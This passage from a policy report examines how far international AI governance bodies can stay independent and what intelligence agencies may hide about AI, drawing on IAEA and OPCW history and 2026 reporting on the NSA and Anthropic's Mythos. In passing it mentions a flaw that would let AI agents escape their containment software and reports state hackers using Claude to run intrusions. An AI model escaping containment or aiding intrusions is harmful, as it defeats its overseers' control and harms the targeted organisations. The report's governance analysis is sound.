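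The Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, provided these are publicly disclosed. The public can therefore see who pays, but one donor could still fund most of the work. A drafter could cap each donor's share, or put all donations into a common fund that donors cannot earmark.

The IAEA has much more money and much stronger rules about its staff. Its statute forbids the Director General and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. However, the Director General works under the authority of the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. Each year the outgoing Board designates some of the next Board's members, largely from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. The leading nuclear states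 therefore keep their seats more or less permanently.

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and also makes large donations. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out and suspended its payments, returning in 1983 after the agency confirmed that Israel could take part fully. The dispute was about a member's right to attend, and no inspector had to change a finding, but inspectors' salaries come from the same budget.

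Governments also lend the IAEA "cost-free experts" and pay their salaries. These experts owe their loyalty to the agency while they work there, though many will later return to a ministry or national laboratory that decides their next promotion. The UN had a similar arrangement in the 1990s, when mostly rich countries lent its peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Developing countries, which could not afford to do the same, objected to the influence this gave rich countries, and in 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase the practice out.

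An AI body would find it hard to refuse borrowed staff, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for companies or government institutes. It could reduce the risk of divided loyalties by choosing the individuals itself, paying them from its own budget, and keeping them off cases involving their own government or former employer.

### What the host government controls

A body's host country decides who may enter to work there. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, where the UN has another large office, but a new AI organisation with only one building would not have that option.

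The agreement with the host should therefore guarantee entry for staff, experts and delegates of every member. Drafters should look closely at any security exception, since the host could use it to keep out an inspector it dislikes. The UN panel is less exposed to this risk because it can meet anywhere, and Spain offered to host its first in-person meeting.

### Renewal as a means of pressure

A government that wants to end a body's work may only need to wait for the body's mandate to run out. From 2009, a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. In March 2024, after the panel had begun to report on Russia's arms dealings with North Korea, Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members had voted for renewal, but the panel closed at the end of April.

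The AI panel is better protected. The resolution sets no expiry date, so opponents would apparently need a majority to close the panel at the 2027 review, and no state has a veto in the Assembly. The weak point is timing, because the experts will write their first full report shortly before governments discuss the panel's future. The Assembly could change or end the panel well before the members' terms end on 11 February 2029.

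The panel's new members in 2029 will depend on a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can block, although none of them can remove a scientist from the list. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali that the other 14 Council members supported.

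Renewal gives members similar power over the head of the IAEA, who can serve any number of four-year terms. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had publicly doubted its claims about Iraqi nuclear weapons. It found little support on the Board and eventually joined the consensus to reappoint him. The Board's size helped ElBaradei because one member out of 35 could not block him alone.

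A leader may also want another job that members can block. In November 2025 Argentina nominated the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, to be the next UN Secretary-General, a post he could get only if no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed him. That gave five states with nuclear weapons power over something he wanted, though it does not show that he softened any finding. Leaders could serve one long term without renewal and then be barred for a few years from posts that need a member's approval. This would remove most of the pressure, but some good candidates would not apply.

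### How the United States removed José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The OPCW checks that its members destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. In May 2000 its members unanimously reappointed him, a year early, for a second term due to end in May 2005.

By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani to leave. It accused him of mismanagement, confrontational conduct and seeking inappropriate roles for the organisation. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while Washington was building its case for war. Bustani believed this was the real reason the United States wanted him out. US officials denied it, and the votes do not show who was right.

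The United States first asked Brazil to recall Bustani, although he worked for the OPCW, not Brazil. Bustani refused to resign. In March the United States asked the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, to pass a motion of no confidence in him. The motion needed the votes of two-thirds of the whole Council but won only 17, with five against and 18 abstentions.

The United States then called a special session of all the members. Many delegates feared that it would withhold its dues, 22% of the budget, from an organisation already short of money. On 22 April 2002 the members voted to dismiss Bustani by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A decision there needed two-thirds of those present and voting, and abstentions did not count, so 48 votes were enough even though the OPCW had 145 members. The treaty described how to appoint a Director-General but contained no procedure for removing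 one.

Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review such a decision by its highest organ. In Judgment 2232 of July 2003, the tribunal rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that if members could end an appointment entirely at their discretion, officials would be open to political pressure. Members could still dismiss a leader in exceptional cases such as grave misconduct, but only through a fair procedure. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term, less what he earned elsewhere, and €50,000 in moral damages.

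The ruling found in Bustani's favour, awarded him compensation and gave later heads of organisations a precedent to cite. It did not return him to office, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had replaced him a year earlier. The OPCW paid the award from funds contributed by all its members, so the ruling cost the United States very little. Iraq had not joined the treaty, and the United States had invaded it in March 2003. Any government with enough votes could remove another head in the same way if it were prepared to pay compensation.

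The warning signs came early and were public: a request to the leader's home country, accusations that no independent inquiry had tested, and a second vote in a different forum after the first had failed. A drafter can make each step harder:

- The rules can list the grounds for dismissal and require an independent inquiry first.
- A vote to dismiss can need two-thirds of all members, which in 2002 would have meant 97 votes instead of 48.
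- The leader can stay in office until a tribunal has ruled, with a short deadline so that an incompetent one does not stay for years.

These protections would need adapting for the UN's AI panel. The resolution has no clause on removing a member, so the Assembly might claim that power, as the OPCW's members did. The experts are not UN staff, so they would probably have no employment tribunal to go to.

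### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO, the newest of these bodies, has a founding agreement but is still settling many of its working rules. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August: 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States or its main Western allies. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI institutes that includes the United States, so joining one does not rule out joining the other.

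The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), so the organisation has much the same gap as the UN panel. A Council of all members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. Had all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would carry a decision if only those 20 voted. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just short of two-thirds. He describes no veto or extra votes for China.

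China's advantage may be greatest at the start. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, and signatories do not count as members until they ratify. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, ahead of every other signatory. If the organisation began with three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and China would need only one partner to adopt the financial regulations and rules of procedure. Magliveras sees a risk that the organisation would become a bilateral arrangement. Later members could change those rules only with a two-thirds majority.

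Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The scale may also take account of their level of development and ability to pay. The organisation can also earn revenue from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. Magliveras mentions no limit on how much one donor may give, so a large Chinese AI company could become an important funder if the Council agreed.

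The headquarters will be in Shanghai, so China will decide on visas under whatever host agreement it reaches. SESEC reported that the organisation was still finalising its leadership and governance in August. Magliveras explains that the Council elects its own chair each year, taking geographical balance into account, but he mentions no rule for appointing or dismissing the head of the Secretariat. Anyone checking the organisation's independence should look for that rule first, because the Secretariat will do the daily work and the chair may change every year.

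### The four bodies compared

| Control | UN panel | IAEA | OPCW | China's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Open call; Secretary-General recommends 40 names | Governments propose candidates for Director General | Executive Council recommends a Director-General | Leadership still unsettled in August 2026 |
| Appointment | General Assembly, in one vote on the list | Board appoints, General Conference approves | All members, meeting as a conference | Council elects its chair; no known rule for the Secretariat's head |
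| Budget | Existing UN resources and public donations | Members' dues and large donations | Members' dues | Dues, contributions and project revenue |
| Staff | UN Secretariat | Own staff and experts on loan | Own staff, including inspectors | A Secretariat, with rules to come |
| Seat | No separate headquarters | Vienna | The Hague | Shanghai |
| Renewal | Mandate review from September 2027; terms end in 2029 | Four-year terms, no limit | Four-year terms, two at most | No known rule |
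| Dismissal | No clause | No clause in the statute | No clause in the treaty; 2003 ruling requires fair procedure | No known rule |

The UN panel does best on appointments, since it took office over the objection of the leading AI power and no government can edit its findings. It is weaker on funding. The IAEA and OPCW have trained staff and regular income, but a few large contributors could seriously damage them by refusing to pay. OPCW members now approve the budget two years at a time (OPCW, 2020), which makes sudden cuts by majority decision somewhat less likely but does not help if a member fails to pay. It is too early for a firm verdict on China's organisation, though an early ratification, the seat and an unsettled leadership together give one member unusual room to shape it.

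Even perfect rules on all seven points would not help a body find out what its members keep secret. The OPCW's inspectors start from each member's own declaration of its chemical weapons, and they would still have to do so if nobody could dismiss the Director-General.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can slightly worsen the shortage of information. A panel that excludes everyone with ties to a government, as Morse and colleagues proposed for the main committee, loses the people most likely to know what an intelligence agency's models can do. Even if the panel admitted them, secrecy laws would still forbid them to tell the other members.

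## What could an intelligence agency be holding back?

An intelligence agency could be hiding an AI model, an adaptation of a model, or how it uses one, including the targets, operations and results. An adaptation is whatever the agency adds to a trained model, such as further training on classified data, or tools for searching intercepted messages or breaking into computers. If an international body asks only whether an agency has secret models, an agency that has adapted a commercial model to attack foreign networks could honestly answer no.

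### How long each secret could last

A secret model is the hardest of these to keep, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and specialists who mostly work for companies. An agency can more easily get early access to a company's model, but that advantage soon fades. Anthropic withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. By late August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced a growing number of models with similar abilities. An agency whose only advantage was early access to Mythos would have been ahead for a few months.

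Adapting a model takes much less: a copy of the model, some classified data and a small team with security clearances. The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure data centres, according to The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review. Previously, models could read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. A company might therefore not know what the adapted version of its model can do.

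An agency's adaptation of a commercial model could stay secret for years, since nobody outside the agency has the data needed to reproduce it. Each adapted copy will fall behind as better commercial models appear, but the agency can train the next model on the same data. Some military versions are public. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil, which service members can use for sensitive but unclassified work (Fortune, 2026).

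An agency's uses of AI can stay secret longest, often for decades, because the records identify targets and methods. But they can also become public within weeks. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and by 19 February Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had described a dispute over the use of Anthropic's Claude model in the raid.

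Using a secret attack sometimes reveals that the attacker knows it. In 2012 researchers examined Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, and found that its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate with an unpublished version of a mathematical attack.

Disclosure rules should cover models, adaptations and uses separately. A government might agree to declare that an agency has adapted a certain model, even if it would never say what for.

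### Secret leads in cryptography

Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of public science before. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, the making and breaking of codes.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step by having the recipient publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them. James Ellis, at Britain's GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

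Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. The following year, three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. Outsiders learned of this lead only when GCHQ acknowledged the work in December 1997, more than twenty years after they had caught up.

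In the second case, the secret lasted longer. In differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the differences pass through each step of the cipher. Patterns in the results can reveal the key. Researchers at IBM knew the technique by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA knew it too, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, an IBM designer, confirmed IBM's earlier discovery.

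This lead was visible in the published cipher, which contained tables of numbers that made it resist an attack critics had not yet discovered. Nobody would explain how the tables were designed, and critics suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in them. An AI body could misread a government's behaviour just as badly, for instance in interpreting the Trump administration's request, reported in December 2026, that AI companies pause some cryptography research.

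These discoveries needed a few mathematicians and little equipment. A large AI model needs chips that a handful of companies make, as much power as a city, and engineers whom AI companies pay far more than governments do. Suppliers, utilities and former colleagues can notice such a project. The cryptographic cases are a better guide to whether an agency could hide an idea about AI than whether it could hide a large model, because a small team could discover something like a cheaper training method and keep it secret.

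### What a secret frontier model would cost

US intelligence agencies would find it hard to build everything themselves, judging by a rough estimate of the power and money required. A current frontier training cluster, the linked chips on which a developer trains a model, draws about one gigawatt, as much as some 800,000 American homes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expected several US sites to reach that size during 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion.

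The US government publishes its total intelligence budget but few details. For the 2026 fiscal year it requested $115.5 billion, made up of $81.9 billion for the national intelligence programme and $33.6 billion for the military one. The table compares Huang's price with that total, on the assumption that chips last four years. It leaves out electricity, staff and the extra cost of a secure building.

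| What the agencies would pay for | Cost | Share of one year's intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|
| A one-gigawatt cluster, bought at once | $50–60 billion | 43–52% |
| The same cluster, spread over four years | $12.5–15 billion a year | 11–13% |
| Three months' use of such a cluster | $3.1–3.8 billion | About 3% |

Buying a cluster outright would take about half of a budget that also pays for satellites, listening stations and salaries. The cluster would also be hard to hide. The NSA's data centre in Utah was designed for 65 megawatts, about a fifteenth of a gigawatt, and journalists reported its size and power needs before it opened.

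The spy agencies are also reportedly short of chips. In May 2026 current and former officials told the New York Times that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for them. Congress still had to approve the money, and the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere to buy computing capacity sooner, according to the article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). At Huang's price, $9 billion would buy 150 to 180 megawatts, less than a fifth of a frontier cluster.

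The officials said the shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and far more electricity than older secure data centres can supply. Officials who want $9 billion have a reason to stress a shortage, and the White House declined to discuss it. But their account fits the chips' power and cooling requirements. If it is true, the agencies probably had no frontier cluster of their own, because such a cluster would have had enough chips to run a commercial chatbot.

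A wholly secret American frontier model therefore looks unlikely, but the estimate leaves several possibilities open:

- An agency could rent a company's cluster for a few months. At about $3 billion to $4 billion this is affordable, though failed experiments could multiply the bill, and the company would have to keep the secret.
- The money could come from the rest of the defence budget, which is several times larger than the intelligence budget.
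- A model built only for codebreaking or hacking might need far less computing power than a general one.
- An agency could steal a finished model and pay none of the training cost.

The shortage may also be temporary. The New York Times article mentions a $50 billion effort by Amazon, whose cloud service runs most of the agencies' classified AI models, to upgrade its government computing. Because Amazon is paying, the investment need not appear in the intelligence budget. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon has also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes another planned AI cloud, for spies and the military, that will run in data centres accredited for highly classified work. The companies announced these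 projects themselves, so an AI governance body can use press releases to track part of the growth in secret computing, but not to learn what the agencies run there.

### What US officials have said

At an industry event in Maryland in late August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He said that the agency had used AI for decades and was now trying more aggressively to obtain newer models because of their abilities. He did not name the companies involved or the models in use, or say whether any developer had let the agency see an unreleased one. His remark suggests that the NSA depends on commercial models, but it doesn't prove that the agency has no strong model of its own, since it would want to test other people's models either way.

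Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports a more routine use. In September David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" of the data it collects. He was speaking largely about the near future, which suggests much of this work was still at an early stage.

The NSA also has a public web page for its AI security centre, the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which is named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The page describes defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in AI systems and advising the companies that supply the military. It calls the agency "a leader" in the technology, a claim outsiders cannot check.

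The Pentagon has been more open about where its models come from. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September that the military had been "solely reliant on one model". Axios had reported in February that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models after a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had by then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which reported Michael's remarks, also quotes an unnamed official who could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

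Michael's remarks are good evidence that the military had no comparable model of its own in general use. A small group inside an intelligence agency could still have had one, because classification can hide a system from most of the government.

### What unnamed sources have reported about Mythos

Much of what the public knows about the NSA and Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April two of them said that the agency was using Mythos Preview, the first version, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). About 40 organisations had access to the model then, but Anthropic had named only 12. In May officials told the New York Times that the White House chief of staff had authorised the NSA to continue, and that a classified contract that would bar the model's use on Americans' data was nearly ready.

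The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use and customise the model. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* gives the number as about half a dozen. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers assisted in live operations. If the report is right, the NSA was adapting the model in some way, and a few Anthropic employees knew about it.

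The most specific account came in August, when current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One repeated this in its report on Kosiba. Finding a weakness is a step towards a break-in, but the officials did not say the agency had broken into anything with the model's help.

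The NSA also lost some of its access for a time. On 12 June Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its newest models or transfer them within the United States. An unnamed official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic said it had to cut off access to comply. A week later the NSA told some of its analysts that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though one of the article's two sources thought the agency could still use earlier versions. Quartz (2026) reports that on 26 June the government restored access to the model for about 100 companies and federal agencies.

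This episode shows how much the type of access matters. An agency that uses a model through a company's service can lose access overnight. If the agency runs its own copy on a classified network, the company may be unable to withdraw the model or see how it is used. A global AI governance body should therefore ask who holds the copy of the model that an agency uses. A government may be able to answer that without describing any operation.

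Even a senator with access to secrets can pass on a misleading account of them. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a story that has been much repeated. The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was part of an authorised test of internal networks. The public cannot identify that official.

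### How the June 2026 order makes test results secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for examining powerful commercial models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, create classified tests of how well a model can hack. The order gave them 60 days, working with other offices.
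2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. If it is released to the public later, the NSA could have it for well over a month before ordinary users do. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision on coverage, rather than a civilian body such as the US standards agency.

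A national security directive, also issued in June, covers the government's own use of AI. According to Defense One, it directs intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay and to buy from several suppliers. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that it also directs the FBI and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies.

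Together, these measures bring the companies closer to the NSA and make some knowledge about commercial models secret. The government's best measurement of a model's hacking ability could stay classified even if anyone can buy the model, so a product that millions of people already use could have an undisclosed capability. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn something about its own product that it isn't allowed to tell an international body.

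In August the White House told developers that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Kosiba's remarks later that month did not establish that the scheme was fully working or that any company had handed over a model.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It is less clear whether companies can refuse in practice. The export-control letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order, and the official who spoke to Axios said that the letter followed the company's refusal to delay a release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA's checks resemble a secret regulatory regime. He names no source for this and does not identify the models. If he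 is right, a body that relied on the text of the order would misjudge how the United States regulates AI.

Safety measures can also be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working on secret safety measures with AI companies. An outside assessor could therefore underrate a model's safeguards as easily as its dangers.

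### What is known about China and Russia

The evidence on Chinese and Russian agencies is much thinner. Neither government publishes an intelligence budget, so nobody can repeat the cost estimate for them. Most of the public evidence comes from rival governments or from companies that caught someone misusing their products.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, which gives its agencies a legal basis for seeking help from Chinese AI companies. The law does not show what the agencies have asked for. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers with links to China's armed forces had adapted an open-weight model from the US company Meta to gather and process military intelligence. The researchers had published a paper on the work, so it was probably not China's most sensitive project.

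Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic noticed because the hackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of it. In October 2026, the NSA and FBI jointly warned about Chinese government-linked hackers who combine automated and hands-on methods (NSA, 2026). Those automated methods don't necessarily involve AI, since hackers have used simple scripts for decades.

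The clearest Russian case dates from July 2025, when Ukraine's cyber emergency team described malicious software that used a Chinese open-weight model to write commands for searching an infected computer and copying its files. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments identify with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A Russian agency was probably trying out a public model, and the case gives no sign of a secret Russian one.

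A country's computing power is some indirect evidence of what its agencies could be holding back. According to the UN panel, China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers, and all countries other than China and the United States together have roughly 10%. Russia would therefore struggle to train a frontier model openly, let alone in secret. China can clearly train strong models, but it is hard to tell how much of its industry's work its agencies can see or direct.

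Even news about the NSA can reach Chinese readers through the American press. In September the Chinese state outlet Global Times relayed a Washington Post report that the NSA planned new internal organisations for AI and for China (*NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, 2026). Western reporters rarely get comparable details about China's Ministry of State Security. A body that ranked states by the secret uses of AI that have become public would put the United States far ahead, partly because American officials talk to journalists. The body should publish how much it could find out about each state alongside any such comparison.

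## Would the NSA share its capabilities with an international body?

The NSA would probably give an international body some evidence about other countries' AI and some warnings about software flaws. It would almost certainly refuse to describe its current methods for breaking into computers or reading encrypted messages. If the body asks for all of this at once, the NSA is likely to refuse the whole request because of the most sensitive part, so the body should ask for each kind of information separately.

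The NSA's willingness to share would probably depend on what the body asked for. If the body suspected a state of secretly training a model that an agreement forbids, it could ask for intercepted messages about that state's data centres, and the US government might welcome the chance to expose a rival. It could also ask about a flaw that lets AI agents escape from the software meant to contain them. Answering would help protect American companies, though the NSA might lose a way into someone else's network. If the body asked what the NSA's own adapted models can break into, an honest answer would show every other member what to defend without benefiting the United States.

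### What US law allows

Section 3047 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which dates from 1996, bars the US government from giving intelligence to the UN, its affiliated organisations or their staff until the President certifies to four committees of Congress that procedures are in place to protect sources and methods. The Director of National Intelligence must also have worked with the UN to make sure it follows those procedures. The President can waive these requirements by certifying in writing that sharing is in the national security interests of the United States, and may not delegate either decision.

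The law therefore makes sharing difficult without forbidding it. A president can certify the safeguards of a body that has vetted staff, secure rooms and rules on who can read what, but needs a waiver to share intelligence with a body that lacks them. In 2010 Congress dropped the requirement for a yearly report to it on the types and volume of intelligence shared with the UN, which made even the quantity harder to track.

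Section 3047 clearly covers the UN's scientific panel. It probably covers the IAEA too, since the IAEA has a formal relationship with the UN, though the section does not define "affiliated". The international network of AI institutes does not belong to the UN, so section 3047 would not apply to it, but the ordinary rules on secrets still would. Under those rules, an American official who passes classified material about codes or intercepted communications to an unauthorised person risks up to ten years in prison. Section 3047 also preserves the Director's power to protect sources and methods, so the government can refuse a request even after the President has certified the body's procedures.

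Agencies can lawfully share some secret intelligence by writing a version that leaves out how they obtained it. They call this version a "tear line", after the line on the page that separates it from the more secret text above. A tear-line report for an AI body might name a data centre and a date but not the informant who works there.

Much of what the NSA knows comes from allies, and intelligence services do not pass on a partner's information without its consent. An international body could not get the NSA's information from Britain instead, because Britain would need American permission to share it. The English Court of Appeal tested this rule in 2010 when it published seven paragraphs summarising what the CIA had told Britain about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary had warned that the United States might share less intelligence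 as a result. The judges published the paragraphs largely because an American court had already made the mistreatment public. In 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government that wants to expose a violation may have to reveal how it found out. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Five days later the United States played the UN Security Council recordings of the pilot's radio messages, which a Japanese listening station had intercepted. The recordings were damaging evidence against the Soviet Union, but playing them also revealed that Japan could intercept Soviet military radio. Soviet forces reportedly changed their frequencies afterwards.

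The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organisation can ease this problem if it can keep secrets. A state then shows its evidence to a few officials, who analyse it and act on it without publishing it. They tested this using new data on the intelligence that states had disclosed to the IAEA and an analysis of all known nuclear proliferation cases. They found that strengthening the agency's protection of intelligence led states to share more and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) repeats the result within a wider argument about secrecy in international organisations.

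The finding is plausible, but other causes are hard to rule out. The IAEA began to handle intelligence more seriously in the early 1990s, as the Cold War was ending and soon after the Gulf War had exposed an Iraqi weapons programme that its inspectors had missed. Both events gave governments new reasons to share intelligence, regardless of how the agency stored it. The data also omit any disclosures that are still secret.

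The need for such sharing is less doubtful. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, points out that inspectors and spies have complementary strengths. States allow inspectors onto their territory because they see them as legitimate, while intelligence agencies are better at finding the first sign of a hidden site. An inspectorate that refuses all intelligence avoids involvement in spying but may never learn which sites to inspect.

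AI makes the dilemma worse in one respect. Sharing a satellite picture of a large data centre would reveal little about an agency's capabilities, since private companies sell similar pictures. But the important fact is usually which model runs inside, and an agency would learn that from an informant, an intercepted message or a break-in. The most useful evidence would therefore be the most damaging for the NSA to share.

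### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows both the uses and limits of shared intelligence. North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a material used in nuclear bombs, on a single occasion in 1990.

Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and had the dust analysed. Plutonium's composition changes as it ages, and the samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste that North Korea had shown the inspectors did not match the plutonium, so there was probably more waste and more plutonium.

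US satellite pictures showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like nuclear waste stores and that North Korea appeared to have disguised. Arms controllers count such satellites among a state's "national technical means", its own tools for monitoring other states. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work.

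On 22 February 1993, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked at American satellite images in a closed session. Three days later, the Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. North Korea objected that the IAEA was acting on material from a hostile state, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

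The IAEA never carried out the special inspection. A 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme and postponed the question of its history. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Sharing the intelligence worked at the Board as its supporters had hoped, because governments that might have doubted an American accusation could see the evidence. It could not get inspectors into the disputed sites at Yongbyon. The agency's case was also strong because it had its own dust samples as well as the satellite images. An AI body with only an American tip about a secret model would be in a weaker position, since training a model leaves no comparable residue for inspectors to sample.

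### What the supplying state gains

Carnegie and Carson warn that protected sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence and conflicts with the aim of openness. The United States can steer an investigation without lying by reporting its suspicions about China and withholding those about an ally. The other members may never find out what it withheld.

Secrecy also makes it harder for an accused state to defend itself. From 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. The agency was not allowed to give Iran copies of much of this material, and Iran called it forged. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The suspicion was therefore broadly right, but Iran still had reason to complain about having to answer documents it could not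 examine.

The evidence a government shares is sometimes false. In February 2003 the US government gave the IAEA letters about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency soon found that they were poor forgeries. One bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before. The IAEA could expose the forgeries because it had the letters themselves. A tear-line report would have given it much less to check.

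An international body can use a member's intelligence and still limit that member's influence. It can treat a tip as a reason to investigate, and require some evidence of its own before it accuses a state. It can give the accused state a written summary of the allegation. Each year it can publish how many tips each member supplied and how many produced results, without describing their content. The other members would then at least know if nearly all the tips came from one government.

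### How the US government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

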